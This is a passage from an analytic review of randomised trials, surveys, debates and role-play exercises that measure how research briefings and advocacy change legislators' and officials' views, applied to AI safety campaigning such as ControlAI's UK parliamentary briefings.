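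Lack of access can't explain the advocate's failure, because he met a larger share of his legislators than the staffer did. Camp and colleagues conclude that non-partisan staff may be more credible than outside advocates. The evidence for this is weaker than the raw figures suggest. The staffer's legislators supported bills at a rate more than 10 percentage points above the control group, but the gap falls to 4 points after adjusting for the fact that, by chance, he was assigned more than his share of two very popular bills.

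Even the smaller contrast is uncertain. For legislators in shared offices in the same experiment, Zelizer estimates effects of 4.4 points for the staffer and 0.7 for the advocate, each with a standard error of more than 3.5. Chance alone would often produce a gap of that size. The advocate's true effect could plausibly have been as large as the staffer's, or it could have been negative. The staffer's effect is believable because the 2015 trial, which was larger, found almost the same number, but no second trial has tested the advocate's effect.

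The comparison also involves only two people, a staffer and a campaigner. According to Camp and colleagues, the staffer had also given the previous year's briefings, so he was Zelizer, one of the experiment's designers, who had already met most of the house. He outperformed the campaigner, which could be because legislators trust staff or because he was good at briefing them.

### Lobbyists who worked for universities

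The other three experiments took place in a professional, full-time legislature in the Northeast. In two of them, the lobbyist for a private college emailed more than 200 legislators about money in the state budget for student aid and college buildings. The lobbyist asked all of them to tweet in support, and also sent a random group a page of research. In the second year, the lobbyist sent a copy by post as well. In the last experiment, the president of an association of colleges sent economic forecasts to half of the 196 legislators and nothing to the rest.

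Receiving the research made no detectable difference to whether legislators tweeted support. Over the first two years, legislators who never received it tweeted support 2.4 per cent of the time, those who received it in one year 3.2 per cent, and those who received it in both years 1.2 per cent. In the last experiment, nobody in either group tweeted.

These results are weaker evidence against lobbying than they look. Almost nobody took the actions that the researchers counted, so an email would have had to be very persuasive to produce a measurable effect. A legislator can also support a budget line without tweeting about it. Camp and colleagues also point out that the lobbying began after the proposals were largely settled. Lobbyists may have more influence on what goes into a bill than on who signs it. The fellow in Senator Kelly's office, for example, had her effect by writing a consumer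 education bill.

The setting may matter too. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbying changed legislators' public positions when the lobbyist took a staffer to dinner, but not when they talked in the capitol. This is only one experiment, but if its result is right, a university that invites company executives to its dinners and schedules professors in the afternoon may be giving the executives a better chance to persuade policymakers.

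### Is a professor a staffer or a lobbyist?

A professor who visits a legislator partly resembles both of Zelizer's messengers. The professor usually has no client, like the staffer, and so is free to point out a bill's faults. But the professor is also an outsider, like the advocate, and many people who work on AI safety want a particular outcome. CSER, for example, has described part of its work as lobbying.

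A university's name is probably not enough to set an academic apart from a lobbyist. The lobbyist in the Northeast put his college's logo at the top of the research page, with no visible benefit. However, he was asking for money for colleges, whereas a professor who explains how aviation authorities collect incident reports isn't asking for anything. A professor who ends the same talk by asking a legislator to sponsor a reporting bill is closer to being an advocate.

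Legislators say they would welcome academics. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, an interview study on health policy, participants thought closer ties with universities would make them less reliant on lobbyists. One wanted academics to contact them more, so that evidence would drive their ideas for bills. Participants also favoured joint workshops and policy fellowships. But Republican legislators' stated liking for economic evidence did not lead them to open more emails that offered it.

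Zelizer was an academic with a research agenda, but legislators treated him as staff because he worked for their caucus, sat at a small desk in one of their offices and briefed them on bills they would have to deal with anyway. A scientist on a year's fellowship in a Senate office is in much the same position, unlike a professor who visits for a day, however neutral the professor's slides are. The fellow could lose this advantage if colleagues came to see them as representing the foundation or company that paid their salary.

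An intermediary may offer some of the same benefit to outsiders. The researchers in Crowley's trial were also outsiders, but a non-partisan team introduced them after asking what the office needed and ruling out lobbying, so they could answer a question the staffer had already asked. Crowley and colleagues didn't compare them with researchers who arrived without an introduction, so the intermediary's value remains a reasonable guess.

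A direct test would randomly assign legislators to receive the same page on an AI bill from either a professor or a caucus staffer. It would need to be much bigger than the 2016 experiment. If one messenger left cosponsorship at 8 per cent and the other raised it to 12 per cent, the test would need about 880 legislator-bill pairs per messenger to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At four bills per legislator, that means 220 legislators per messenger, more than most state legislatures could supply in a single year.

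### Mayors in Brazil and officials in Pakistan

Two trials outside the United States studied people who carry out policy as well as those who vote on it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In its first experiment, mayors were willing to pay for the results of evaluation studies and changed their beliefs after hearing them, giving more weight to larger studies.

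The second experiment concerned reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap way to collect more tax. The researchers invited a random group of municipalities to a session on the evidence that such letters work, and later checked which municipalities were using them. Learning about the research made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters. That is the effect on municipalities that actually heard the research. The effect of being invited (the intention-to-treat effect) would be smaller, and is the one comparable to the staffer's 4 points.

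This is instrumental use, which is rare elsewhere in the experimental evidence, but reminder letters are a very easy case. They cost little, bring in money, fall within a municipality's own powers, and face no opposition from industry.

*Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, by Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, describes a trial in Pakistan that randomly assigned senior officials to training in causal inference, the methods economists use to tell whether a policy caused a result. The officials read a popular textbook on the subject and did exercises based on it. A comparison group had similar training based on a self-help book, so the trial could separate the effect of the subject from the effect of being picked for a course. Those who studied causal inference came to value quantitative evidence more, were willing to pay more for it, and responded more strongly to trial results when they chose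 between policies.

Training officials in causal inference might not help AI safety groups in the way they would expect. An official who has learned to ask for a control group may ask for one when a professor warns of an AI catastrophe, where none exists. Governor Newsom demanded empirical evidence when he vetoed California's safety bill, and a course in causal inference could encourage similar responses. But a well-trained official would also see through a company's claim that its product is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. Which effect would be larger probably depends on whether the course covers how to make decisions when evidence is poor as well as how to analyse good evidence.

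### From these trials to AI safety

| Trial | Participants | What they received | Main result | Organised opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley and colleagues | 96 congressional offices | Meetings with matched researchers | About 23 points more offices introduced bills with research language | Varied with the bill |
| Zelizer, 2015 | 76 state legislators | A staffer's briefing on four bills | Cosponsorship up about 5 points | Little, except to one flawed bill |
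| Camp and colleagues, 2016, staffer | 29 state legislators | A staffer's briefing on four bills | Cosponsorship up about 4 points | Little |
| Camp and colleagues, 2016, advocate | 24 state legislators | The same information from an advocate | No detectable effect | Little |
| Camp and colleagues, 2016–18, colleges | About 200 state legislators each time | Emailed research from college lobbyists | No detectable effect on tweets | Competition for state money |
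| Hjort and others | 2,150 Brazilian municipalities in two experiments | Research findings | Use of reminder letters up 10 points | None to speak of |
| Mehmood and others | Pakistani officials | A course in causal inference | More demand for quantitative evidence | None |

Some features of these trials carry over well to AI policy. Staffers who are told only that their boss wants to do something about AI are good candidates for a needs assessment. The obscure parts of an AI bill are much like the veterans' bills, because few members will have a fixed opinion on how many days a developer should have to report an incident, or on which agency should read the report. A one-page report and a fifteen-minute briefing could matter on such details. However, Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a prominent subject like Obamacare, and a ban on superintelligence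 is becoming similarly prominent.

The Brazilian result probably carries over best to decisions that an official can take alone. For example, a regulator could decide without a vote to use a university's test on the AI tools it buys. If the test is cheap and has been shown to catch real faults, that decision is somewhat like the decision to send reminder letters. But much of what safety groups want would require companies to do something expensive to prevent an event that has never happened, so no trial can show a legislator that the rule works.

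Zelizer's lack of opponents is a more serious difference. In the state where he worked, none of the 737 groups with registered lobbyists represented veterans. The legislature had also abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs some years earlier, and the typical House member's cosponsorship of veterans' bills then fell from 12.5 to 4.7 per cent. He was offering information that hardly anyone else supplied. Congress is also short of expertise on AI, but several of the world's richest companies are keen to provide it.

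Competing lobbying by companies could reduce the effect of an academic briefing, because a lobbyist may respond to it soon afterwards. It could also make the briefing more valuable, because without the briefing the policymaker's office would hear only from the company. The existing trials can't show which is right, because none of them varied whether the other side responded.

Zelizer's results suggest how contested briefings might go. His neutral reports gained signatures mainly from legislators who were already close to the sponsor, so a safety group should expect to strengthen support among its allies more often than it converts opponents. The flawed bill lost support among members who had heard about its flaw, even though the sponsor fixed it before the vote. A company that circulates a list of drafting errors in an AI bill may therefore reduce support for the bill even if amendments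 later correct them.

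## Views before and after talks, debates and role-play exercises

Researchers who ran trials of briefings counted bills, signatures and tweets, but didn't ask policymakers how dangerous they thought AI was. Organisers of a talk and a debate about whether AI threatens humanity's survival did ask their audiences this, before and after each event, but those audiences were members of the general public.

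### A book talk at Harvard

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event. Soares wrote the study with Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department and moderated the event.

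Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, talked with Kestin for about 35, and took questions from the audience for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. He asked, for instance, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, since they learn from human data and may be better at interpreting human goals. The audience therefore heard some opposing arguments, but from a moderator rather than a debate opponent.

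Attendees answered an anonymous online poll. For the main question, they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and the averages use the midpoint of each range (50% for an answer of 40% to 60%). They also said how confident they were in that estimate and whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

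About 180 people came, of whom 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match both answers for 89 people. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this was a move of only one answer range. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

The people who knew least about the subject moved most. The numbers of people below come from the paper's percentages.

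| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

(One more person had never heard of the subject, and by subtraction must have moved up.)

Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and eight left it unchanged. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from Kestin's objections, though they accept that two decreases are weak evidence of a trend. A simpler explanation for the eight unchanged estimates is that those experts had already heard Soares's case.

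The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so people's answers may have depended on whether the event had changed their minds. Those who had changed their minds might recall knowing only "a little" beforehand, while those who hadn't might recall already knowing the subject well. This would produce a similar table even if newcomers were no easier to persuade. The organisers could have avoided the problem by asking about familiarity in the first survey.

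People's average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among those with little familiarity. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates also tended to gain confidence, which they take as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but a fluent speaker with a bad argument would have the same effect. It is also not clearly good if an hour makes newcomers much more confident about a question on which experts still disagree.

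### What else could explain the rise

Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. Some may have had to leave, and others may have been unimpressed. The 89 people who answered both gained an average of 6.4 points, or about 570 in total. If the views of the other 40 had not changed, the mean shift across all 129 people would be about 4.4 points. If nobody else in the room had changed their views either, the mean shift across the whole room would be about 3.2 points.

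The missing 40 would have had to lower their estimates by an average of 14 points to cancel out the rise among the 129, which is hard to believe of people who had just heard a case for the opposite view. The missing answers may well exaggerate the shift, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

Self-selection is a bigger limitation, because people who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are not typical. Before the talk, their median estimate was 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Of the audience, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Differences in dates and wording may explain part of the gap; for example, the researchers' survey didn't tell them to assume that companies would proceed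 unimpeded. Self-selection can't explain why people's own answers rose during the evening, but it makes it risky to expect the same rise in others, such as legislative aides sent by their bosses.

Some people may also have changed their answers to please the hosts. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and note that anonymity reduces the pressure without removing it. If six of the 29 people who moved up did so only to be agreeable, each by one 20-point range, they would account for 1.3 of the 6.4 points.

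The study also had no control group. This matters less than it would in a survey with weeks between the two rounds, because the news had little time to change anybody's mind. But people asked about extinction twice in one evening may answer differently the second time, whatever they hear in between. The most useful comparison would be with a similar audience that spent the hour listening to a sceptic. If that audience's estimates fell by six points, the sensible conclusion would be that audiences move towards the speaker's view, whatever it is.

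The paper's statistical tests don't reveal any of these problems. Kestin and Soares calculate that their result is 3,734 times more likely under the pattern they observed than if upward and downward moves were equally common. That is a good reason to rule out chance, but the figure would be the same if all 29 people had moved up to please Soares.

### The Munk Debate on AI

In a debate, an audience's wish to be polite to a speaker need not favour one side. On 22 June 2023, a sold-out hall in Toronto heard four researchers debate whether AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio spoke for the motion, and Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against it, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Munk Debates is not a university, but academic safety researchers take part in its events. Stuart Russell had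 argued for a similar motion against Mitchell on its podcast, according to his centre CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

The audience voted before and after Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), and the organiser reports a swing of minus 3 per cent and a win for the side against the motion. A reader copied the full tallies from the organiser's page into a comment on von Wendt's forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. They show that support for the motion fell from 67 to 64 per cent and opposition rose from 33 to 36 per cent. The comment and a blog, Global Nerdy, both put the winners' gain at 4 per cent, probably because of rounding.

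According to von Wendt, the voting system broke down for the second vote, and the organiser asked the audience to vote by email later. The first result he saw was 61 per cent in favour, but he didn't know how many people had replied. Even if 500 had, and they were a random sample of the hall, their result could easily have been four points away from everyone else's. People who answer an email about a debate are not a random sample, so the debate may not have changed the audience's views at all.

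The side that gains votes wins a Munk Debate, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it, so Tegmark and Bengio lost with nearly two-thirds of the audience behind them. The rule is meant to be fair to whoever starts with the less popular view, but it may favour them too much. Because 67 per cent of the audience was in favour at the start, LeCun and Mitchell had 67 people in every hundred to win over, while their opponents had 33.

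The official result is almost exactly what would have happened if neither side had been more persuasive than the other and one person in ten on each side had switched for no particular reason. The motion would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, so support would have fallen from 67 to 63.6 per cent.

In that example, 10 per cent of the audience changed their minds. Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of its audience had changed their opinions, but that figure was the net swing. A three-point swing could occur even if a quarter of the audience changed sides, as long as nearly as many went one way as the other. The Harvard survey matched each person's answers, so it could show that 29 people moved up and six moved down, which can't be worked out from totals alone.

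Audience members can also manipulate the swing between the two votes. A supporter of one side who first votes for the other side, then votes honestly at the end, is wrongly counted as a convert. There is no evidence that anyone did this in Toronto, but people at the Harvard talk had no reason to try it because there was no contest to win.

Estimates of the risk rose after an hour-long talk by one advocate, but support for the claim that there is such a risk fell slightly after a debate with advocates on both sides. This is only weak evidence that a talk's effect comes mostly from the absence of an opponent, because the questions were different, the events were almost three years apart, and the debate's result may be noise. Still, a safety group should expect a debate to change views less than a talk does. At the Toronto debate, 92 per cent of the audience said beforehand that they were open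 to changing their minds, but the totals hardly changed.

It seems plausible that a view formed at a debate would last longer than one formed at a talk. Someone who has already heard LeCun's objections won't be surprised when a company's lobbyist repeats them a month later, but someone who has heard only Soares might be. The second surveys don't show whether this is true, because the Harvard audience answered on the same evening and the Toronto audience answered too soon afterwards to show what they thought a month later.

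### Intelligence Rising

Role-play exercises, including the simulations at Stanford's boot camps, are based on the idea that people who have played the part of a government during a race to build powerful AI will understand the pressures better than people who have listened to a lecture about them. The exercise with the most published detail is Intelligence Rising, which Shahar Avin of CSER conceived after taking part in a three-person role-play at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed the game, and the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen it since 2022, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*.

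A standard session has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. Players act as politicians and their advisers in major states, or as executives at leading technology companies. Each round represents two years, and a game usually covers ten to fourteen years.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version of a role-play game for eight players, who worked in pairs to run the American government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, the players negotiated and then chose public and secret actions. Each organisation divided a limited supply of skilled researchers, called "talent", between basic research and products. Players rolled a die for every unit of talent on a project to see whether it succeeded, and success with simpler technologies unlocked more advanced ones. A running "world chaos" score tracked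 the damage.

A facilitator decides what the players' other actions lead to, and begins each turn by describing how the world has changed. In one freer game, three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, but most people were content because of a universal basic income. Someone had built an artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities, and estimates of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. After a game, the facilitator reveals what the players hid from each other. The players then discuss what surprised them, how well they pursued their characters' goals, and where they think the facilitator got the consequences wrong.

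By the end of 2019, the designers had run more than 30 events for groups of three to 70 people. CSER says players have included several cohorts of doctoral students in AI and people at leading AI laboratories. The intended audiences include government policy teams, but CSER doesn't say how many officials have played.

### What the designers learned

Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but not of what the head of an AI laboratory does day to day. Players got more out of the game if they already knew something about AI and about how the relevant organisations make decisions. The number of options grew as the technology advanced, which could overwhelm people. A busy official with no background in AI may therefore need a briefing first, or a simpler game.

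Others are about AI itself. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), facilitators describe recurring patterns from 43 games over four years. An outside party questioned them in a structured way, which is better than letting them choose which anecdotes to report.

It is hard to know how well such patterns reflect the real world. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes in the freer games depended heavily on the facilitator's own model of the world. If the facilitator believes that races between AI companies tend to end in disaster, races in the game will tend to end that way too, and after 43 games this will look like a well-established pattern. Players can object in the discussion at the end, but they have usually thought about the subject less than the facilitator has.

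There is some independent evidence that role-play can improve predictions. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict what the parties to a conflict would decide. Both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted with each other predicted the real decisions much more accurately. This supports using role-play as a forecasting tool, at least for conflicts with a few identifiable parties, but it has little bearing on whether a legislator who plays the game will later think or vote differently.

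### Have the players changed?

CSER surveys Intelligence Rising participants before and after the game, and also collects facilitators' assessments and observations from the game itself. Its page says that publications based on these will appear "shortly", but the two papers don't include the survey results. The 2019 paper reports that satisfaction appeared high and that most players were interested in playing again, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave participants' evaluations to later work. For now, the evidence that the game changes anyone's views consists of the impressions of the people who run it.

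Even a large measured rise in players' estimates of the risk would show that the game works as its designers intend, but not that the new estimates are more accurate. CSER's first aim for the game is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" to its audiences, and four hours of acting out a catastrophe probably does that. But vivid events tend to feel likely whether or not they are. A game about an AI boom that ends poverty would have the same problem.

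Participants' views might also shift in different directions depending on the roles they play. Avin and colleagues cite a study by Babcock and others in which people interpreted the same briefing material differently according to their assigned role. An official who plays the chief executive of an AI company for an afternoon may come away more worried about competition between companies, or more sympathetic to the people who run them.

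Newer exercises have spread to other settings. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* advertises a session in which Technology Strategy Roleplay, Google DeepMind and a British government research agency present Science 2030, a game about the next five years of AI in science. The British Parliament has also shown some interest in the method, though not for AI. UPEN's *How a research team turned ‘game designers’ could innovate Parliament’s ability* (2024) describes a researcher on a placement in Parliament's science office who worked on an exercise about a crisis in the Arctic in 2035. A similar placement would be a natural way to introduce parliamentary staff to an AI exercise.

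### Measuring change in policymakers

A safety group that already runs talks or games for policymakers could get much better evidence with a few changes. The most valuable would be to allocate places by lottery, as Stanford could do with its applicants, but with a waiting list for those who lose. If 160 legislative staffers signed up for a session on AI risk, the organisers could randomly choose half to attend in March and have the rest attend in May, surveying everyone in February and again in late April. The April survey would measure what had lasted several weeks after the first session. Everyone would get to attend, which would make the lottery easier to defend to a congressional office.

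If the shifts in staffers' answers varied about as much as those at Harvard, a study would need very roughly 160 people, 80 in each half, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 6.4 points. Stanford's boot camp would need more than three years' intake to fill each half. A twelve-player game would need seven sessions before the April survey, and in practice more, because people who play together influence each other, so twelve of them provide less information than twelve independent people.

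Somebody other than the speaker should send the survey, preferably without mentioning the event, so that staffers don't give answers just to please the speaker. The organisers would also have to follow up with people who don't reply.

The questions matter as much as the design. The Harvard survey asked about the risk if companies continue largely unimpeded, and a staffer who answers 70 per cent might conclude either that the government should step in or that nothing it does will help. Members don't vote on probabilities, so it would be more useful to ask whether developers should have to report serious incidents within fifteen days, what that would cost a small company, and which agency should receive the reports.

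Organisers also need to consider whom they are measuring because, if the pattern at Harvard is real, a group can produce a large average shift by filling the room with newcomers. The staffers who draft AI bills are rarely newcomers, and they may be more like the Harvard attendees with "a great deal" of familiarity, three-quarters of whom didn't change their views. A small shift among those staffers might affect a law more than a large shift among people who will never work on it.

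Role-play exercises allow a further test that talks don't, and it doesn't require a waiting list. Facilitators could assign roles at random, then compare the views of staffers who played regulators with those of staffers who played company executives. If the two groups left with different views on incident reporting, the role would have to be the cause, since everyone had the same facilitator, four-hour session and fictional catastrophe.

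## What officials say and what briefers count

The audiences at Harvard and in Toronto were members of the public. For *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed elected officials, asking the same questions twice. In the spring of 2022, 524 officials from American counties, municipalities and townships answered. A year later, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, 504 did.

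### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Most officials expected AI to bring more surveillance (83 per cent), more misinformation (69 per cent), weaker data security (64 per cent) and more political polarisation (59 per cent) between 2025 and 2050. Just over half expected it to threaten American democracy. These worries are mostly about how people will use AI, not about AI systems pursuing their own goals. Most also thought AI would be good for innovation, though far more expected it to cut local jobs than to add them.

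Stricter privacy rules had the most support (80 per cent), followed by retraining for workers (76 per cent). Regulation to make sure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair" had 72 per cent support. Safety groups should be careful about quoting that last figure, because an official who cared only about biased hiring software could also support such regulation.

| Percentage of officials who thought that | 2022 | 2023 |
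|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated (all officials) | 56 | 74 |
| AI should be regulated (Democrats) | 75 | 84 |
| AI should be regulated (Republicans) | 43 | 68 |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be positive | 37 | 22 |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be negative | 35 | 55 |

The gap between the parties on regulation halved in one year, from 32 points to 16. The changes are too large to be due to chance, though some of them could reflect differences in who replied each year. Hatz and colleagues also accept that ChatGPT may not have been the only cause.

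Few of these officials are likely to have attended a university briefing on AI, so the table shows roughly how far opinion can move without one. A university that had surveyed Republican councillors in 2022, taught them about AI, and surveyed them again in 2023 would probably have recorded a rise of about 25 points in support for regulation even if its teaching had no effect.

The figures are out of date, since they predate most state laws on AI and all the incidents of 2026. They also come from local officials, who don't write the laws that safety groups care about most. Only 30 per cent of the officials thought they were likely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. About the same share felt informed enough to make them, while 52 per cent did not.

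### Why officials don't use research, and whether they listen to it

Officials in other fields also say they lack information. A 2014 systematic review by Oliver and colleagues covered 145 studies, most of them about health policy. The most commonly reported barriers were poor access to good, relevant research and research that arrived too late. Collaboration with researchers was among the things that most often helped.

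Officials are comfortable giving these reasons. An official who ignored a study because it was politically awkward may prefer to tell an interviewer that it came too late. If officials simply rejected unwelcome evidence, better access to it would achieve little.

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, tested this in a national survey of American state and local policymakers. He showed them established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings were easier for most Republicans to accept, such as evidence that rent control reduces the supply of housing, and others were easier for Democrats. He compared officials who had seen the findings with others who had not, and compared the same officials' answers before and after seeing them. Officials who saw the findings moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party.

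This is more encouraging than Zelizer's trial, in which briefings gained signatures mainly from legislators who already tended to agree with a bill's sponsor. Both results could be right, because an official risks nothing by answering a survey, whereas cosponsoring a bill publicly links a legislator to a colleague. A legislator might accept every fact in a briefing and still not want to be seen helping the other party.

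Lee also used findings that experts largely agreed on. Experts still disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, so a safety group can't give officials a settled answer. It may do better with narrower claims that few experts dispute, such as the claim that developers can't fully explain why their systems behave as they do.

### A briefing, then a request

The fullest published record of briefings on AI risk comes from ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that could outdo humans at every intellectual task). The record is useful because ControlAI openly asks policymakers for support and counts those who give it, which university groups rarely do.

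García Martínez (2025) describes her method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She began by looking for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she switched to emailing strangers and following up until they answered. She then briefed each member for about 45 minutes, usually with one colleague.

García Martínez starts with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She shows the member its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the main AI companies. She says she lacks the authority to make such a claim convincingly on her own. She then explains in plain language how developers train AI systems and why they struggle to control them. Finally, she asks the member to publicly support a campaign statement.

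She estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Many staffers wanted to learn more but said they had no time. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Parliamentarians welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions", which is also a reason for holding closed briefings in Congress.

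García Martínez judges a briefing by whether parliamentarians then do something that takes effort or commitment, such as giving a signature, introducing her to a colleague or offering to sponsor an event. She doesn't count compliments as evidence that it worked, because parliamentarians are polite and rarely say that a meeting wasted their time. Her measure is better than the feedback forms that follow most university events.

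### What the signatures show

| Date | Briefings in the UK | Supporters | Share who signed after a briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians | – | About 1 in 3 |
| January 2026 | – | Over 110 | About 1 in 2 |
| February 2026 | 126 to parliamentarians, 14 to staff alone | Over 100 | – |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 | 48.5% |
| 30 July 2026 | – | More than 125 | – |

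The February figures come from García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the January figures from a summary of the group's impact report by Andrea (2026), who works there, and the July figure from Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026). The 5 May figures come from an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about doing good as effectively as possible. The assessment isn't independent, because both writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They disclose all of this, and conclude that donors should give ControlAI more money.

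The 48.5 per cent success rate covers only members who took a meeting and had not already supported the cause. Members who give 45 minutes to a meeting on AI risk are probably more open to the argument than those who decline. By lgonza's estimate, ControlAI has signed up about 9 per cent of all UK parliamentarians, which is the better guide to what a similar campaign can expect from a whole legislature.

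The success rate also doesn't account for all 125 signatures. Even if each of the 160 meetings had been with a different member, 48.5 per cent would be about 78 people, so around 47 must have signed without being persuaded at a briefing. The assessment attributes five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Others presumably came through colleagues or from members who already agreed.

Later briefings seem to have worked better than earlier ones. A third of the first 70 members would be about 23 signatures, which leaves about 55 from the next 90 meetings, or roughly 60 per cent. García Martínez may have become better at explaining the subject, and members may have found it easier to sign once colleagues had. She reports that growth sped up after the first 40 to 50 supporters, who began to introduce her to others. Those introductions may have brought in members who were easier to persuade.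 AI was also in the news more often, which may have helped. The signature counts alone can't show how much each of these mattered.

ControlAI collected 125 signatures in sixteen months. The assessment compares it with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top, given its small staff and lack of contacts. Its record looks less exceptional on MPs alone. Only 93 of the 125 signatories sat at Westminster, and about half of those were MPs, or about three a month. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, or seven a month. It also had a well-connected director, a sympathetic press and a public that already wanted a referendum, so ControlAI's ranking depends largely on how much allowance one makes for those advantages.

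A signature commits a member to less than the campaign's publicity suggests. The statement opens by reporting what Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have said about extinction, which a member can accept as accurate without agreeing with them. It then praises specialised AI, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, but it does not call for a ban. According to the House of Lords Library, that promise was in the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the party to keep its own commitment.

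Signing still carries political risk. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Over a hundred politicians did, which at least shows that they no longer find it embarrassing to take the subject seriously.

### Two debates in the House of Lords

Andrea claims that ControlAI's work "led to" two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. The transcripts are a fairly good way to check this claim, because peers named some of the people who had helped them.

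Lord Fairfax opened the first, on 8 January, and thanked ControlAI for its support in preparing his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Ritchie credited the group's briefings for her understanding that nobody had a technical solution in sight. Two speakers also used ControlAI's wording. Baroness Foster said that AI is "grown, not built", and Lord Goldsmith cited the head of Anthropic's statement that we understand perhaps 3 per cent of how it works. García Martínez had recommended both points as memorable in May 2025.

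Both points were already public, so a peer could have found them elsewhere. But both came up in a debate of less than an hour, and together with the thanks, this is strong evidence that ControlAI influenced what peers said.

It is much weaker evidence that ControlAI caused the debate. Fairfax told the committee that he had first spoken about AI in his twenties and again two years earlier, before ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians. In his question to the government, he quoted the head of MI5, who had warned in October 2025 about AI systems that might evade human control. He might well have asked for a debate without ControlAI's help. Fairfax seems to have used the briefing tactically, whereas Ritchie's remark suggests conceptual use.

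The second debate, on 29 January, was about an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt, who had asked for the debate, and Foster both thanked ControlAI. The peers who spoke were about evenly divided, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). Hunt, Foster, Lord Strasburger, Lord Clement-Jones and the Bishop of Hereford supported a halt of some kind. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and Lord Patel thought it wouldn't work. Baroness Neville-Jones liked the idea but saw no chance of it while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham was more worried about North Korea developing superintelligence first, and Lord Stevenson wanted the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

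The 3 per cent figure was an offhand guess from a podcast, qualified with a "maybe". Clement-Jones repeated it without the "maybe", and it entered the official record as a statistic. This is a small example of what Weiss called endarkenment. ControlAI's own advice makes it more likely, because a message short enough for a politician to repeat leaves little room to express uncertainty.

Neither debate changed the government's position. In the first, the minister said that most AI should be regulated where people use it, and that he personally thought a single bill covering everything would be very difficult. In the second, another minister declined to speculate about legislation. Hunt repeated the argument the following month in an article, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

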